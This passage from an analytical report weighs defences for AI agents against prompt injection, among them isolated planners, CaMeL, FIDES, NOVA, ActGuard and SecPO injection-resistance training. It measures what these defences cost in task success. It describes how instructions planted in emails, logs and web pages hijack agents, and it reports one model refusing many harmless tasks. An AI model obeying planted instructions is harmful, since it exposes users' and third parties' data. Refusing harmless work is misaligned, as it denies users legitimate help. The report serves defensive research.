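No published study appears to have measured s from the logs of working agents or from a sample of people's jobs. The nearest evidence is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or in trials and a survey of people who work on 86 such systems. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

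This shows that developers can find plenty of useful work for agents that follow a set sequence, but not that most work is like that. The teams said they limited their agents to keep them reliable, and a company that can build only predictable agents will give them predictable tasks. When one of these agents meets something unexpected, the person who steps in does the replanning, so the need for a new plan never appears in the agent's record. The insurance agent can also decide how to carry out each of its three stages, and may change course several times within one, so its fixed outline leaves much more open than a fixed list of tool calls would.

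Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the work ended in November 2025. They offer the results as evidence of how developers approach the problem and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into types but doesn't estimate how common each type is. It recommends a full plan in advance for stable websites where the agent must follow a set procedure, such as company systems subject to audits. Where pages change unpredictably, it recommends choosing one step at a time, for example when software takes several minutes to start up on a server and may fail to start.

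Someone with access to logs could estimate s by having a model write a plan from each request and checking whether the agent needed a step the plan lacked. The check would have to exclude detours the agent could have avoided. The estimate would depend on the planner, because a model that has been told about the shop's emailed codes will include a step for them that another model leaves out. As planners get better at foreseeing obstacles, s should fall even if people keep making the same requests.

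Longer tasks push the other way. If a surprise that requires a new plan has the same chance u of occurring at every step, the share of n-step tasks that need one is

s = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

Six tasks in 97, at an average of 3.5 steps each, imply a u of about 1.8%. At that rate, about 17% of ten-step tasks, 30% of 20-step tasks and 60% of 50-step tasks would need a new plan. These figures are only illustrative, because real surprises cluster in unfamiliar systems and AgentDojo's simulated offices may contain fewer surprises than real offices do. But they suggest that s measured on short tasks will be too low for the day-long jobs that people increasingly give to agents.

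## Better plans and limited feedback as substitutes

A plan needs to change only when something happens that it did not allow for, so one way to reduce the feedback penalty is to write plans that cover more possibilities. Another is to give the planner a little information as it works, in a form that an attacker can hardly exploit. Both approaches recover part of the loss, though some published figures understate the remaining penalty.

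### Plans that test their own predictions

Foerster and colleagues developed a planning method called NOVA for agents that operate a desktop computer. Such an agent normally looks at a screenshot before every click. Under NOVA, the planner never sees the screen. It writes one program from the user's request, and a second model, the *viewer*, answers the program's questions about the screen but cannot change the program. Each part of the program has three steps:

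1. *Observe*: the program asks the viewer to describe the screen, or collects the text of the page.
2. *Verify*: a model compares that description with a state the planner predicted, such as "a website is open in the browser", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. *Act*: the program follows the branch written for that answer. To click on something, it asks the viewer where the item is, clicks there and checks whether the screen changed.

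In one task, the user says only "Browse the natural products database", and the browser is already open at the medical site drugs.com. GPT-5's plan tests for three starting points: an open website, an empty search page and the bare desktop. If a website is open, the program looks for the site's own search box, using two descriptions of it and two ways of finding it. It then runs the search, checks whether the resulting page is relevant, and searches the wider web if not. The link to the database is several menus deep. Foerster and colleagues had to tell the planner to explore a site before leaving it, because it tended to look for other databases it knew from training.

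A plan can prepare for every possibility without spelling out every path, because its branches can rejoin. Whether or not the program finds a cookie notice, for example, it continues from the same place afterwards. Five such points with three possible states at each give 3⁵, or 243, different paths, but the plan needs only about 15 short branches. This works as long as what happened at one point doesn't change what the agent should do at the next.

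The programs are still long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo plans. About 90% of the branches depend on something learned while the program runs, such as what the viewer found or whether a click worked.

The planner's instructions greatly affect how many tasks it solves. On 60 tasks, planners with only general instructions and no verification step solved 4 in a single attempt, and planners using NOVA solved 25. However, Foerster and colleagues developed NOVA by studying successful plans on OSWorld, the same benchmark they used to test it. Their instructions also cover routines common in OSWorld tasks, such as dismissing cookie notices. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to other software until someone does the same work for it.

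### NOVA's results with one attempt

OSWorld has 369 tasks in everyday programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Foerster and colleagues first gave three ordinary agents one attempt at each task, then tested NOVA mainly on the tasks each agent had solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks, and another 30 count as solved by default because no script can check them. The paper includes both groups in the success rate it reports for Claude, 37.7% (139 of 369).

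The table shows how many tasks NOVA solved with each viewer. OpenCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are smaller open models trained to operate computers.

| Viewer and tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 it had solved | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA-32B, the 76 it had solved | 22 (28.9%) | 37 (48.7%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the 60 it had solved | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
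| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 checkable tasks | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) | – |

The 57% in the paper's abstract comes from giving NOVA five attempts and the ordinary agent only one. With one attempt each, the retained share is 28.4%.

That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because Claude would probably not solve all 109 tasks again on a second run with full feedback. Foerster and colleagues did not do a second run, so the repeat rate is unknown. They also didn't test NOVA with Claude on the other 230 checkable tasks. If NOVA with Claude had solved none of them, the feedback penalty would be (109 − 31)/339, or 23 percentage points. Any successes there would make the penalty smaller.

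The baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because the researchers stopped the ordinary agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude's published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, or about 75 more tasks than with 15. Measured against that score, NOVA's penalty could be as high as 45 points. Tasks that need more than 15 steps may also be harder to plan in advance, because the planner has more to foresee.

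The paper's claim of a 19% improvement for a small model has the same problem. UI-TARS solved 90 of the 369 tasks in one attempt, counting the 30 default passes, and NOVA solved 107 in three. In one attempt, NOVA solved 81, which is 10% fewer than UI-TARS. Without the default passes, UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 tasks and NOVA solved 51, so NOVA's success rate was 2.7 percentage points lower.

Even this small penalty doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone. UI-TARS has 7 billion parameters and, as an ordinary agent, does its own planning. Under NOVA, the plans came from a much larger model, apparently GPT-5, which Foerster and colleagues used in their cost tests. The isolated agent therefore had a far better planner when it lost its view of the screen. A fair test would compare GPT-5's planning with and without a view of the screen.

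The two agents also often succeeded on different tasks. If the last two rows of the table come from the same runs, NOVA solved 25 of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS, the ordinary agent, had solved, and 26 that UI-TARS had not. NOVA solved 85% as many tasks as UI-TARS overall, but only 42% of the same ones.

More attempts continue to help, with the share for Claude's tasks reaching about 73% after 20. Foerster and colleagues note that a developer could generate many plans at once because the plans don't depend on earlier failures, though the usual limits of pass@k apply. False observations can also influence which branch the program takes. The researchers added checks against this, but the checks didn't reliably prevent it and raised token use to 6.6 times the ordinary agent's.

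### One long plan or many short decisions

NOVA calls its planner once. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, calls it at every step but hides untrusted results behind variable names. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. It reads the emails, and the software stores their text under a name.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
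3. It looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks for the date, time and participants, which remain hidden.
5. It creates the event using the hidden details.

A yes-or-no answer gives the planner at most one bit of information, so k such answers let it distinguish at most 2ᵏ situations. A choice from a list of m options gives at most log₂ m bits. A free-text answer has no such limit, so FIDES records the type of each answer as well as its source. Its rules can then allow an action that depends on a yes or no from an untrusted email but block one that depends on a sentence from the same email.

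With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, weighted as in the previous section. The planner that saw only variable names lost 36 points compared with an ordinary agent, so the questions and the option to read hidden text recovered about 15 of those points. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o could question the quarantined model correctly but often didn't, and that it confused variable names. These are mistakes in using an unfamiliar tool, and better models or training might remove them.

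This version of FIDES was less restricted than the example suggests. Costa and colleagues did not enforce short answers, and with the security rules switched off, the planner could read any hidden text in full. With the rules on, the success rate fell to about 52%. The 61% is therefore too high an estimate for a planner that gets only short answers.

Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to the desktop and compared it with the single NOVA program. Their version let the planner see the results of yes-or-no tests, because without them it could follow only a straight list of steps. This version could take up to 15 on-screen actions and make up to 70 calls in total. The table compares the two on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, but the token use comes from a subset of 17.

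| | Planner called once | Planner called at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 25 | 20 |
| Solved in five attempts | 39 | 40 |
| Tokens, relative to the ordinary agent | 1.88 | 29.6 |
| Model fees for the 17 tasks | $5.40 | $76.07 |

Calling the planner at every step did not measurably improve the results, and it used about 16 times as many tokens, mainly because the planner reread its whole history each time. The isolated planners' token counts cover up to five attempts, so comparing their token use with each other is more reliable than comparing either one's with the ordinary agent's.

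The similar success rates make sense because both planners respond to the same kind of information. A program with branches can react to a yes or no just as a planner called again can. The latter doesn't have to prepare for answers that never come, an advantage that should matter more in tasks with too many possible states to list. But neither planner can learn about something it didn't ask about. At the locked door, if the notice says the door now takes badges, a planner that asks "code, referral or neither?" gets "neither" and still doesn't know what to do.

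*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* describes another desktop agent, whose planner sees the screenshot with the untrusted parts covered. In one run, the planner had to install an add-on for a text editor. It typed a download command containing a value that was read from the screen but hidden from the planner, and a later check confirmed to the planner that the expected text was present. Because the planner could see the general state of the screen, it only had to ask about the covered parts.

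### Replanning under supervision

A planner can also revise its plan freely if something else must approve the revision. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents need this, because an outdated interface or a missing piece of software can break a fixed plan even when there is no attacker. A programmer looking for a bug cannot say in advance which files they will need to read or change, so the permissions have to change with the plan.

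Their proposed agent has four parts. An orchestrator writes a plan and a policy listing what the agent may do. An approver checks both. An executor turns the plan into actions, and an enforcer blocks any action the policy forbids. The agent can revise the plan and policy based on what it finds, but the approver must check the new versions. The approver is usually a language model too, so the researchers would show it only a short, structured description of the change and ask it a narrow question. People would decide any cases still unclear, such as whether to install a package that a website recommends.

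This arrangement preserves much of the agent's flexibility, but the approver must now judge whether a new step is justified. If the step comes from something the agent read, an approver that never sees that text may not be able to tell. Xiang and colleagues describe this as an open research problem and report no experiments.

Mallick and colleagues' tests of the Kaer system on 14 tasks give an idea of how much stricter supervision lowers the success rate. When a step fails, Kaer's planner can make only certain kinds of repair, and only to steps not yet completed. Software rejects the new plan if it uses a capability the user did not allow or sends data to an agent that should not receive it. Kaer's success rate was 13 to 43 percentage points lower than that of a team with full feedback, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for the team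 with full feedback.

Kaer missed failures that agents did not report, so Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each agent's output and can trigger replanning even when the agent reports success. This improved security and, with some of the models, the success rate.

Planning theory offers a way to decide when an agent can skip replanning. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) studies agents that cannot see the full state of the world. Before it acts, the agent chooses a set of possible observations, such as the most likely ones, and checks whether its next planned action would still be good enough after any of them. If the actual observation is in the set, the agent continues with its plan, and otherwise it replans. It can run this check while its current action is under way.

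The set must be small, because a bound that covers every possible observation may be too loose to be useful. The method also needs a model of how likely each observation is, which a language-model agent browsing the web does not have. The method saves planning time without withholding any information from the planner.

### Predicting only the next step

Long plans usually go wrong somewhere, even when each step is fairly predictable. If each prediction is right two times in three, seven in a row will be right only about 6% of the time. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a reason to predict only the next step. Each time its agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it expects to use next. It can still choose another tool, but doing so triggers an inspection before the action runs.

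To estimate which piece of text led the agent to choose the unexpected tool, the inspection hides one piece at a time and measures how the likelihood of that choice changes. It also looks for the source of the action's details, such as an address, even when the tool was expected. If a second model then classifies the suspicious text as an attack, the software removes it and the agent chooses again.

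On AgentDyn, where every task needs a change of plan, the predictions of the next tool were right 59–72% of the time, depending on the model. Plans written at the start matched what the agent later did only 10–16% of the time. A mismatch does not always mean that the plan would have failed, since a task may have several solutions.

The table gives results with DeepSeek V4 Flash when the environment contained prompt injections. Cost is the sum of input and output tokens, weighted by their prices.

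| | No defense | CaMeL | ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tasks completed | 35.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 51.1% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Cost in millions of tokens | 15.5 | 30.9 | 19.5 |
| Seconds per task | 54 | 212 | 106 |

CaMeL was the most secure but completed no tasks. Under attack, ActGuard completed more tasks than the undefended agent because it removed the injected text that would have misled the agent. Without attacks, the two completed about the same share of tasks, 48.3% for ActGuard and 46.7% for the undefended agent.

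ActGuard avoids a measurable penalty by letting the planner read almost everything. This includes hostile text, which another model has to recognize, so ActGuard can't offer the guarantee that an isolated planner does. Someone who can accept a few in every hundred attacks succeeding may prefer ActGuard, but a bank probably would not.

### Reading a web page one element at a time

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that limits what the model sees at any one time instead of what it sees in total. INTACT divides a web page into elements such as links, buttons and paragraphs, then chooses a relevant part of the page. It calls the model separately for each element in that part, showing it only the user's request, a log of the steps chosen so far and that element. The model can propose an action only on that element, so text in an advertisement cannot lead the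 agent to click on something elsewhere. The agent must also ask the user before it acts on content from a third party.

Iqbal compared these plans with plans from the same model reading the whole page at once, on 1,091 real web pages. He reports that isolation lost functionality on 3.7% of the tasks, meaning that a judge model found only the whole-page plan suitable. But the judge could not decide about roughly a third of each planner's plans. On the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, it found the whole-page plan suitable for 95% and the isolated plan for 90%, a penalty of about 5 points.

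Even that is uncertain, because the model that wrote the plans also judged them, and nobody carried out any of the steps. Each plan covers only one page, so the comparison leaves out what happens when the next page is not what the agent expected.

Of the 530 steps missing from the isolated plans, 272 involved elements outside the part of the page that INTACT had selected, and another 150 answered cookie or consent notices. Only 108 involved elements that the planner had examined and decided differently about, so most of the omissions had little to do with reading elements separately. A better way of choosing which part of the page to read might therefore recover many of the missing steps. However, INTACT cannot compare values in different elements, so it could not pick the cheapest of ten flights.

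Planning a task took a median of 55 calls instead of one. It cost 2.1 times as much and took 34 times as long, 83 seconds compared with 2.5. The extra cost was only about a quarter of a cent per task because the provider charges less for instructions it has already processed. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would shorten planning to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this.

### Whether stronger models shrink the penalty

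Foerster and colleagues expect planning in advance to work better as models improve, because changing the planner affected results in their tests more than changing the viewer did. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, replacing UI-TARS with Claude as the viewer raised the five-attempt score only from 65.0% to 68.3%. The table shows how many of 17 tasks each of nine planners solved with UI-TARS as the viewer.

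| Planner | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok-4 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |

GPT-5's lead appears only after several attempts. In one attempt it solved fewer tasks than four other planners, though with 17 tasks these differences could easily be chance. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-5, which solved 3 tasks in one attempt, should solve about 10 or 11 in five. It solved 12. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro should have solved about 14, but it solved 6.

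Foerster and colleagues observed that the two Gemini models and Claude wrote nearly the same plan each time, so a second attempt usually repeated the first one's mistake. GPT-5's result therefore depended heavily on the variety of its plans. The newer GPT-5.1 solved half as many tasks as GPT-5 in five attempts, so a later model is not always a better planner.

Two other studies give better evidence that the penalty shrinks, because they compared each model with and without the restriction. Costa and colleagues found that the gap between FIDES and an ordinary agent, averaged over the four parts of AgentDojo, was 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 with o1, an early reasoning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on professional tasks and found an average penalty of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and about 27 for the other three.

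On the second benchmark, a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, the two strongest models again lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the penalty did not fall steadily as capability rose. One reason may be that very weak models complete few tasks even without CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% without it, so its penalty could not exceed 28 percentage points. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in this benchmark, possibly because it associated them with attacks.

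There is also evidence that stronger models lose more when feedback is limited, because they make better use of it. In the InterCode tests, seeing results helped GPT-4 with database questions far more than it helped weaker models. With Kaer, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Terra with full feedback but lost twice as much when feedback was limited.

Better planning can also make feedback more useful. In the experiments on code for graphics chips, Chong and colleagues found that planning contributed more than feedback overall, but the two stronger models gained more from feedback when they wrote a separate plan, so a good plan did not replace the feedback.

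These findings are compatible. Let F(c) be the success rate with full feedback of a model with capability c, and let B(c) be its success rate when it plans in advance. The penalty is

F(c) − B(c),

so it grows whenever a better model gains more from feedback than from planning ahead, and shrinks when the reverse is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model scores 20% with feedback and 10% without, a better one 70% and 40%, and a very strong one 98% and 85%. The penalty rises from 10 points to 30 and then falls to 13. It must eventually stop growing on any fixed set of tasks, because F(c) cannot exceed 100%.

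Whether the penalty falls to zero depends on the tasks. If the planner could have foreseen every obstacle, B(c) can approach 100%. But if one task in ten requires a procedure that nobody could have guessed in advance, B(c) can't rise above 90%, however capable the planner is. AgentDyn may contain many tasks of this kind, which would help to explain CaMeL's score of zero on that benchmark. Stronger models should therefore remove most of the penalty that comes from poor foresight and clumsy use of restricted tools, but not the part that comes from information available only during the task.

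#### What a proper test would need

No experiment described here measures the penalty across several generations of models under fixed conditions. Such a test would give each model the same tasks with full, limited and no feedback, with everything else unchanged, and include a second full-feedback run as a baseline. Researchers would need to put similar effort into the instructions for each condition, because the difference between general instructions and NOVA's is larger than most differences between models.

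The tasks should be new, so that later models have not seen them in training, and hard enough that the best model doesn't solve nearly all of them with feedback. Researchers should also report results separately for tasks with obstacles a planner could have foreseen and tasks with obstacles it could not. If the penalty for planning without feedback shrinks only on the first group, better planning is the likely cause.

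The test would also have to be larger than most of those described here. Suppose an older model solves 25% of all tasks only with feedback and 5% only without it, while for a newer model the figures are 15% and 5%. Removing feedback would then lower the success rate by 20 percentage points for the older model and 10 for the newer one. With one run per condition, researchers would need about 350 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Foerster and colleagues compared planners on 17 tasks, Mallick and colleagues used 14, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 for their main comparison.

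## Whether developers will keep or restore full feedback

The best-known coding and browser agents still let the planner read the results of its actions, so for most products the question is whether developers will start to limit that feedback.

### What current products let the planner see

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an ordinary closed loop. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and then proposes a plan before it edits any source files. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit get the same loop.

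OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

Even these agents lose some observations. When a conversation gets too long, both products replace it with a shorter version. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second copy of the model that works separately and reports back with a summary. Neither measure isolates the planner from planted instructions, because a summary in ordinary language can carry them.

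Google's browser agent comes closer to isolation. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) says the planner uses the content of web pages to choose its next action, and accepts that this makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it can only approve or reject. After a rejection, the planner gets an explanation and can try something else.

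Parker credits the two-model design behind isolated planners as a partial inspiration for Google's design, but Google isolated the checker and let the planner keep seeing the results of its actions. The checker might misjudge an action because it can't see the text that prompted it. In one AgentDyn task, for example, a shop emails a code that the agent needs to buy a shirt, and the checker would have to infer why buying a shirt involves opening the inbox.

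Chrome also withholds some observations from the planner. If a page contains a frame from a website unrelated to the task, such as an advertisement, the planner does not receive it. Google's first version was simpler and used a single list of sites that the agent could both read and act on.

Personal agents have access to more of a user's life. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer, work across whichever apps the user connects, and go through a separate check before they act. OpenAI also says it trains its models to recognize and ignore prompt injections. A model needs that training only if it reads untrusted text, so a dot's planner probably sees much of what it opens. However, Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the model never sees the password when a dot signs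 in with a login stored in the password manager 1Password. The plan has a blank in place of that one especially sensitive value.

Meta's Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). The virtual machine can limit what a hijacked agent reaches, but the planner inside may still read everything. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reports that researchers found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose private conversations. Either a prompt injection or an ordinary software bug could cause such a breach, so the finding does not show what Muse's planner reads.

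### Why competition favors full feedback

Users notice failed tasks immediately, but the harms that isolation prevents are rare. Suppose someone gives an agent 20 tasks a week, and isolating its planner lowers its success rate by 13.4 percentage points, the average penalty for the two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL. The user would see two or three more failures a week. If isolation prevented one serious harm in every 20,000 tasks, the user could expect to benefit about once every 19 years. The agent's seller would probably lose this customer long before then. Branwen's point that users want outcomes rather than advice also suggests they will choose the agent that finishes more tasks.

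People may not notice the harm even when it happens. In one set of tests in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), attackers succeeded 140 times against a defended model. In 75 of those cases the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

Some of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse could build up a memory of its users' friends, family and contacts. An attacker who got into that memory would obtain private information about people who had no say in how Meta designed the planner. Buyers who consider only their own losses will therefore pay too little for protection.

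The argument is weaker for a provider than for an individual user. A provider with a million users like the one above would expect about 1,000 serious harms a week, enough to attract press coverage and lawsuits. Some buyers also employ people to assess rare risks. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) is written for readers including customers' security, legal and compliance staff, who may care more about a leak than about a few failed tasks.

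### Less feedback to save money and time

Cost and delay also give developers reasons to limit feedback. Codex, like ReAct, resends its growing history at every step. But Bolin notes that the provider can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt, so the model's computation grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. This caching removes much of the financial reason to write the whole plan in advance.

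Caching also makes it expensive to delete observations later. The provider can reuse earlier processing only up to the point where the new prompt first differs from the old one, so if an early result is removed, the provider must process everything after it again. Keeping a bulky result out of the prompt from the start costs less.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that does this. Suppose a manager wants to know which of 20 employees have exceeded their budgets. In the usual loop, the model would make 20 requests and read thousands of expense items. With programmatic tool calling:

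1. The model writes a short program that looks up all 20 employees and compares their spending with their limits.
2. The software runs the program, pausing whenever it needs a result from a tool. These results go to the program and not to the model.
3. The program returns only the employees who exceeded their limits.
4. The model reads this output and decides what to do next.

The program is a branching plan, since it can contain loops and tests, but the agent as a whole still works in a closed loop. It simply looks less often. Anthropic reports the following effects:

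| Type of task | Quality of results | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project management with 75 tools | Unchanged | About 38% fewer billed input tokens |
| Web research | 11% better on average | 24% fewer input tokens |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Unchanged | About 8% higher |

Hiding the intermediate results did no measurable harm in any of these tests, and the web research scores went up, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to read. The model could choose what to leave out and look at more if needed, which an open-loop agent cannot do.

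The customer-service result shows the limit of the savings. Each turn involved only one or two calls, made in sequence. If the model must read one result before it can choose the next call, the program cannot skip that step, and writing the program only adds to the cost. Anthropic also doesn't allow the feature with its tools for operating a browser or a computer desktop, where the next step depends largely on what is on the screen.

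Programmatic tool calling does not protect the planner from prompt injection. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program searches a server's log and returns the last ten error messages. Anyone who can write to the log could put an instruction in an error message, and the model would read it. The savings from programmatic tool calling may lead developers to remove a lot of feedback without making their agents much more secure.

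### A break-even rule

Isolation has to prevent enough harm to make up for the tasks it causes to fail. Let q be the chance per task of a harm that isolation would prevent, H the cost of that harm, Δ the feedback penalty written as a fraction, and V the value of a completed task. Isolation pays when

q × H > Δ × V.

For a task worth $10 and a harm that costs $10,000, a 5-point penalty costs an average of 50 cents per task, so isolation is worthwhile if it prevents at least one harm in 20,000 tasks. A 50-point penalty costs $5 per task, so isolation would have to prevent at least one harm in 2,000 tasks. The table shows the break-even rate for other harms and the same $10 task, using illustrative dollar amounts. The middle row uses Peters-Gill and colleagues' 13.4-point penalty.

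| Feedback penalty | Harm of $100 | Harm of $10,000 | Harm of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 13.4 points | 1 in 75 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 50 points | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The damage a mistake can do matters as much as the penalty for planning without feedback, and developers can reduce that damage without restricting feedback. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse many mistakes, which weakens the case for isolating the planner. But Anthropic points out that the agent cannot undo actions on remote systems, such as a change to a live database.

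Under this rule, the break-even rate also depends on who bears the harm. If buyers bear only a tenth of it, they will want isolation only when harms are ten times as common as the table shows. A law that made providers pay for harm to third parties would bring their break-even rate closer to society's.

The rule counts only the lost value of a failed task, although a wrong answer can also do damage. It omits the possibility that a user who notices a failure will repeat the task with full feedback, which would reduce the penalty. It also leaves out the cost of any extra model calls that isolation requires, and any time that isolation saves people.

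The hardest number to find is q, which depends on how often agents encounter serious attacks, how often those attacks succeed, and how many of them isolation would stop. Laboratory tests measure the success rate and the effect of isolation under artificial conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often agents encounter such attacks.

### Fewer requests for approval

Isolation can also make an agent more useful, because an agent that an attacker cannot easily redirect needs less supervision. Kolluri and colleagues measured the need for supervision by counting the actions that would require a person's approval and the tasks an agent could complete without approval.

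The researchers compared four agents. The *basic* agent sees everything and needs approval for every action with consequences, such as sending a message. The *labeled* agent also sees everything, but the software tracks which data is untrusted or private and asks for approval only when an action breaks a security rule. FIDES, described in the previous section, adds to this tracking by hiding untrusted text from the planner. Prudentia, their own agent, builds on FIDES. It is given the security rules, and before it reads hidden text it must write down why it needs to and what it will do next.

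Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an action with consequences. If the agent reads the email before the user has vouched for it, the software treats everything the agent does afterwards as suspect, and the user must approve all ten actions. If the user first confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

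The table gives the results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed, approvals allowed | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Labeled | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the basic agent and completed twice as many tasks without any approvals. Hiding text accounts for only part of this improvement. The labeled agent, which hides nothing, had a completion rate without approvals 8 points higher than the basic agent's. FIDES added another 14 points, and knowing the rules and planning around them added about 16 more.

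The basic agent needed about 0.74 approvals per completed task, and Prudentia needed 0.09. If each approval took 50 cents' worth of someone's time, Prudentia would save about 32 cents per task. On a task worth $10, that would offset a drop of about 3 percentage points in the success rate due to limited feedback.

The results were less favorable with GPT-4o. Prudentia completed 61.4% of tasks with approvals allowed, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent, so a developer using that model would have given up about 11 percentage points of task completion for the security. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that Prudentia also cost 4 to 10 times as much as the labeled agent, depending on the type of task, and took about twice as many turns. It still cost less than 7 cents per task, and the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

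Another test used browser tasks on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, with planted attacks. Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with all four models. But the user's tasks were all to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner didn't need to read anything an attacker could have written.

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without real people, assuming that a person would approve every necessary action. They also let the planner decide when to read hidden text, but applied tighter rules after it did. Their results therefore support an agent less strict than CaMeL, one that hides untrusted text by default and reads it when necessary.

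Developers can also reduce approvals by using a classifier. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for most interactive use, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The user gets fewer interruptions and the planner keeps its full feedback, but the classifier can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

### Training the model to resist injection

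If a model could read hostile text without obeying it, developers would have much less reason to hide text from the planner. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to do this. Each training example contains a user's request and data with a planted instruction. It also includes a good response that answers the user and a bad one that follows the planted instruction.

An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also rewarded the good response, but it tried to preserve the model's abilities by keeping it close to the original model's behavior on the same text. This worked against the training, because the original model tends to obey planted instructions. SecPO instead compares the new model with the original model's behavior on clean text. Let π₀ be the original model, π the model in training, x_clean the request with harmless data, and x_inj the same request with an instruction planted in the data.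 The goal is

π(· | x_inj) = π₀(· | x_clean),

meaning that the trained model should respond as the original would if nobody had planted anything. With y₁ as the good response and y₂ as the bad one, training minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x_inj) / π₀(y₁ | x_clean)] − β log [π(y₂ | x_inj) / π₀(y₂ | x_clean)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely the model must stay to the original.

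Chen and colleagues also used much harder examples. While training a smaller model, they had another language model write up to 240 versions of each planted instruction and kept the one that worked best against the model at that point. They then reused these instructions to train Qwen. The table gives percentages.

| | Original Qwen | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn tasks solved | 71.7 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
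| AgentDojo tasks solved | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| AgentDojo: standard attacks that succeeded | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo: attackers who succeeded within 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

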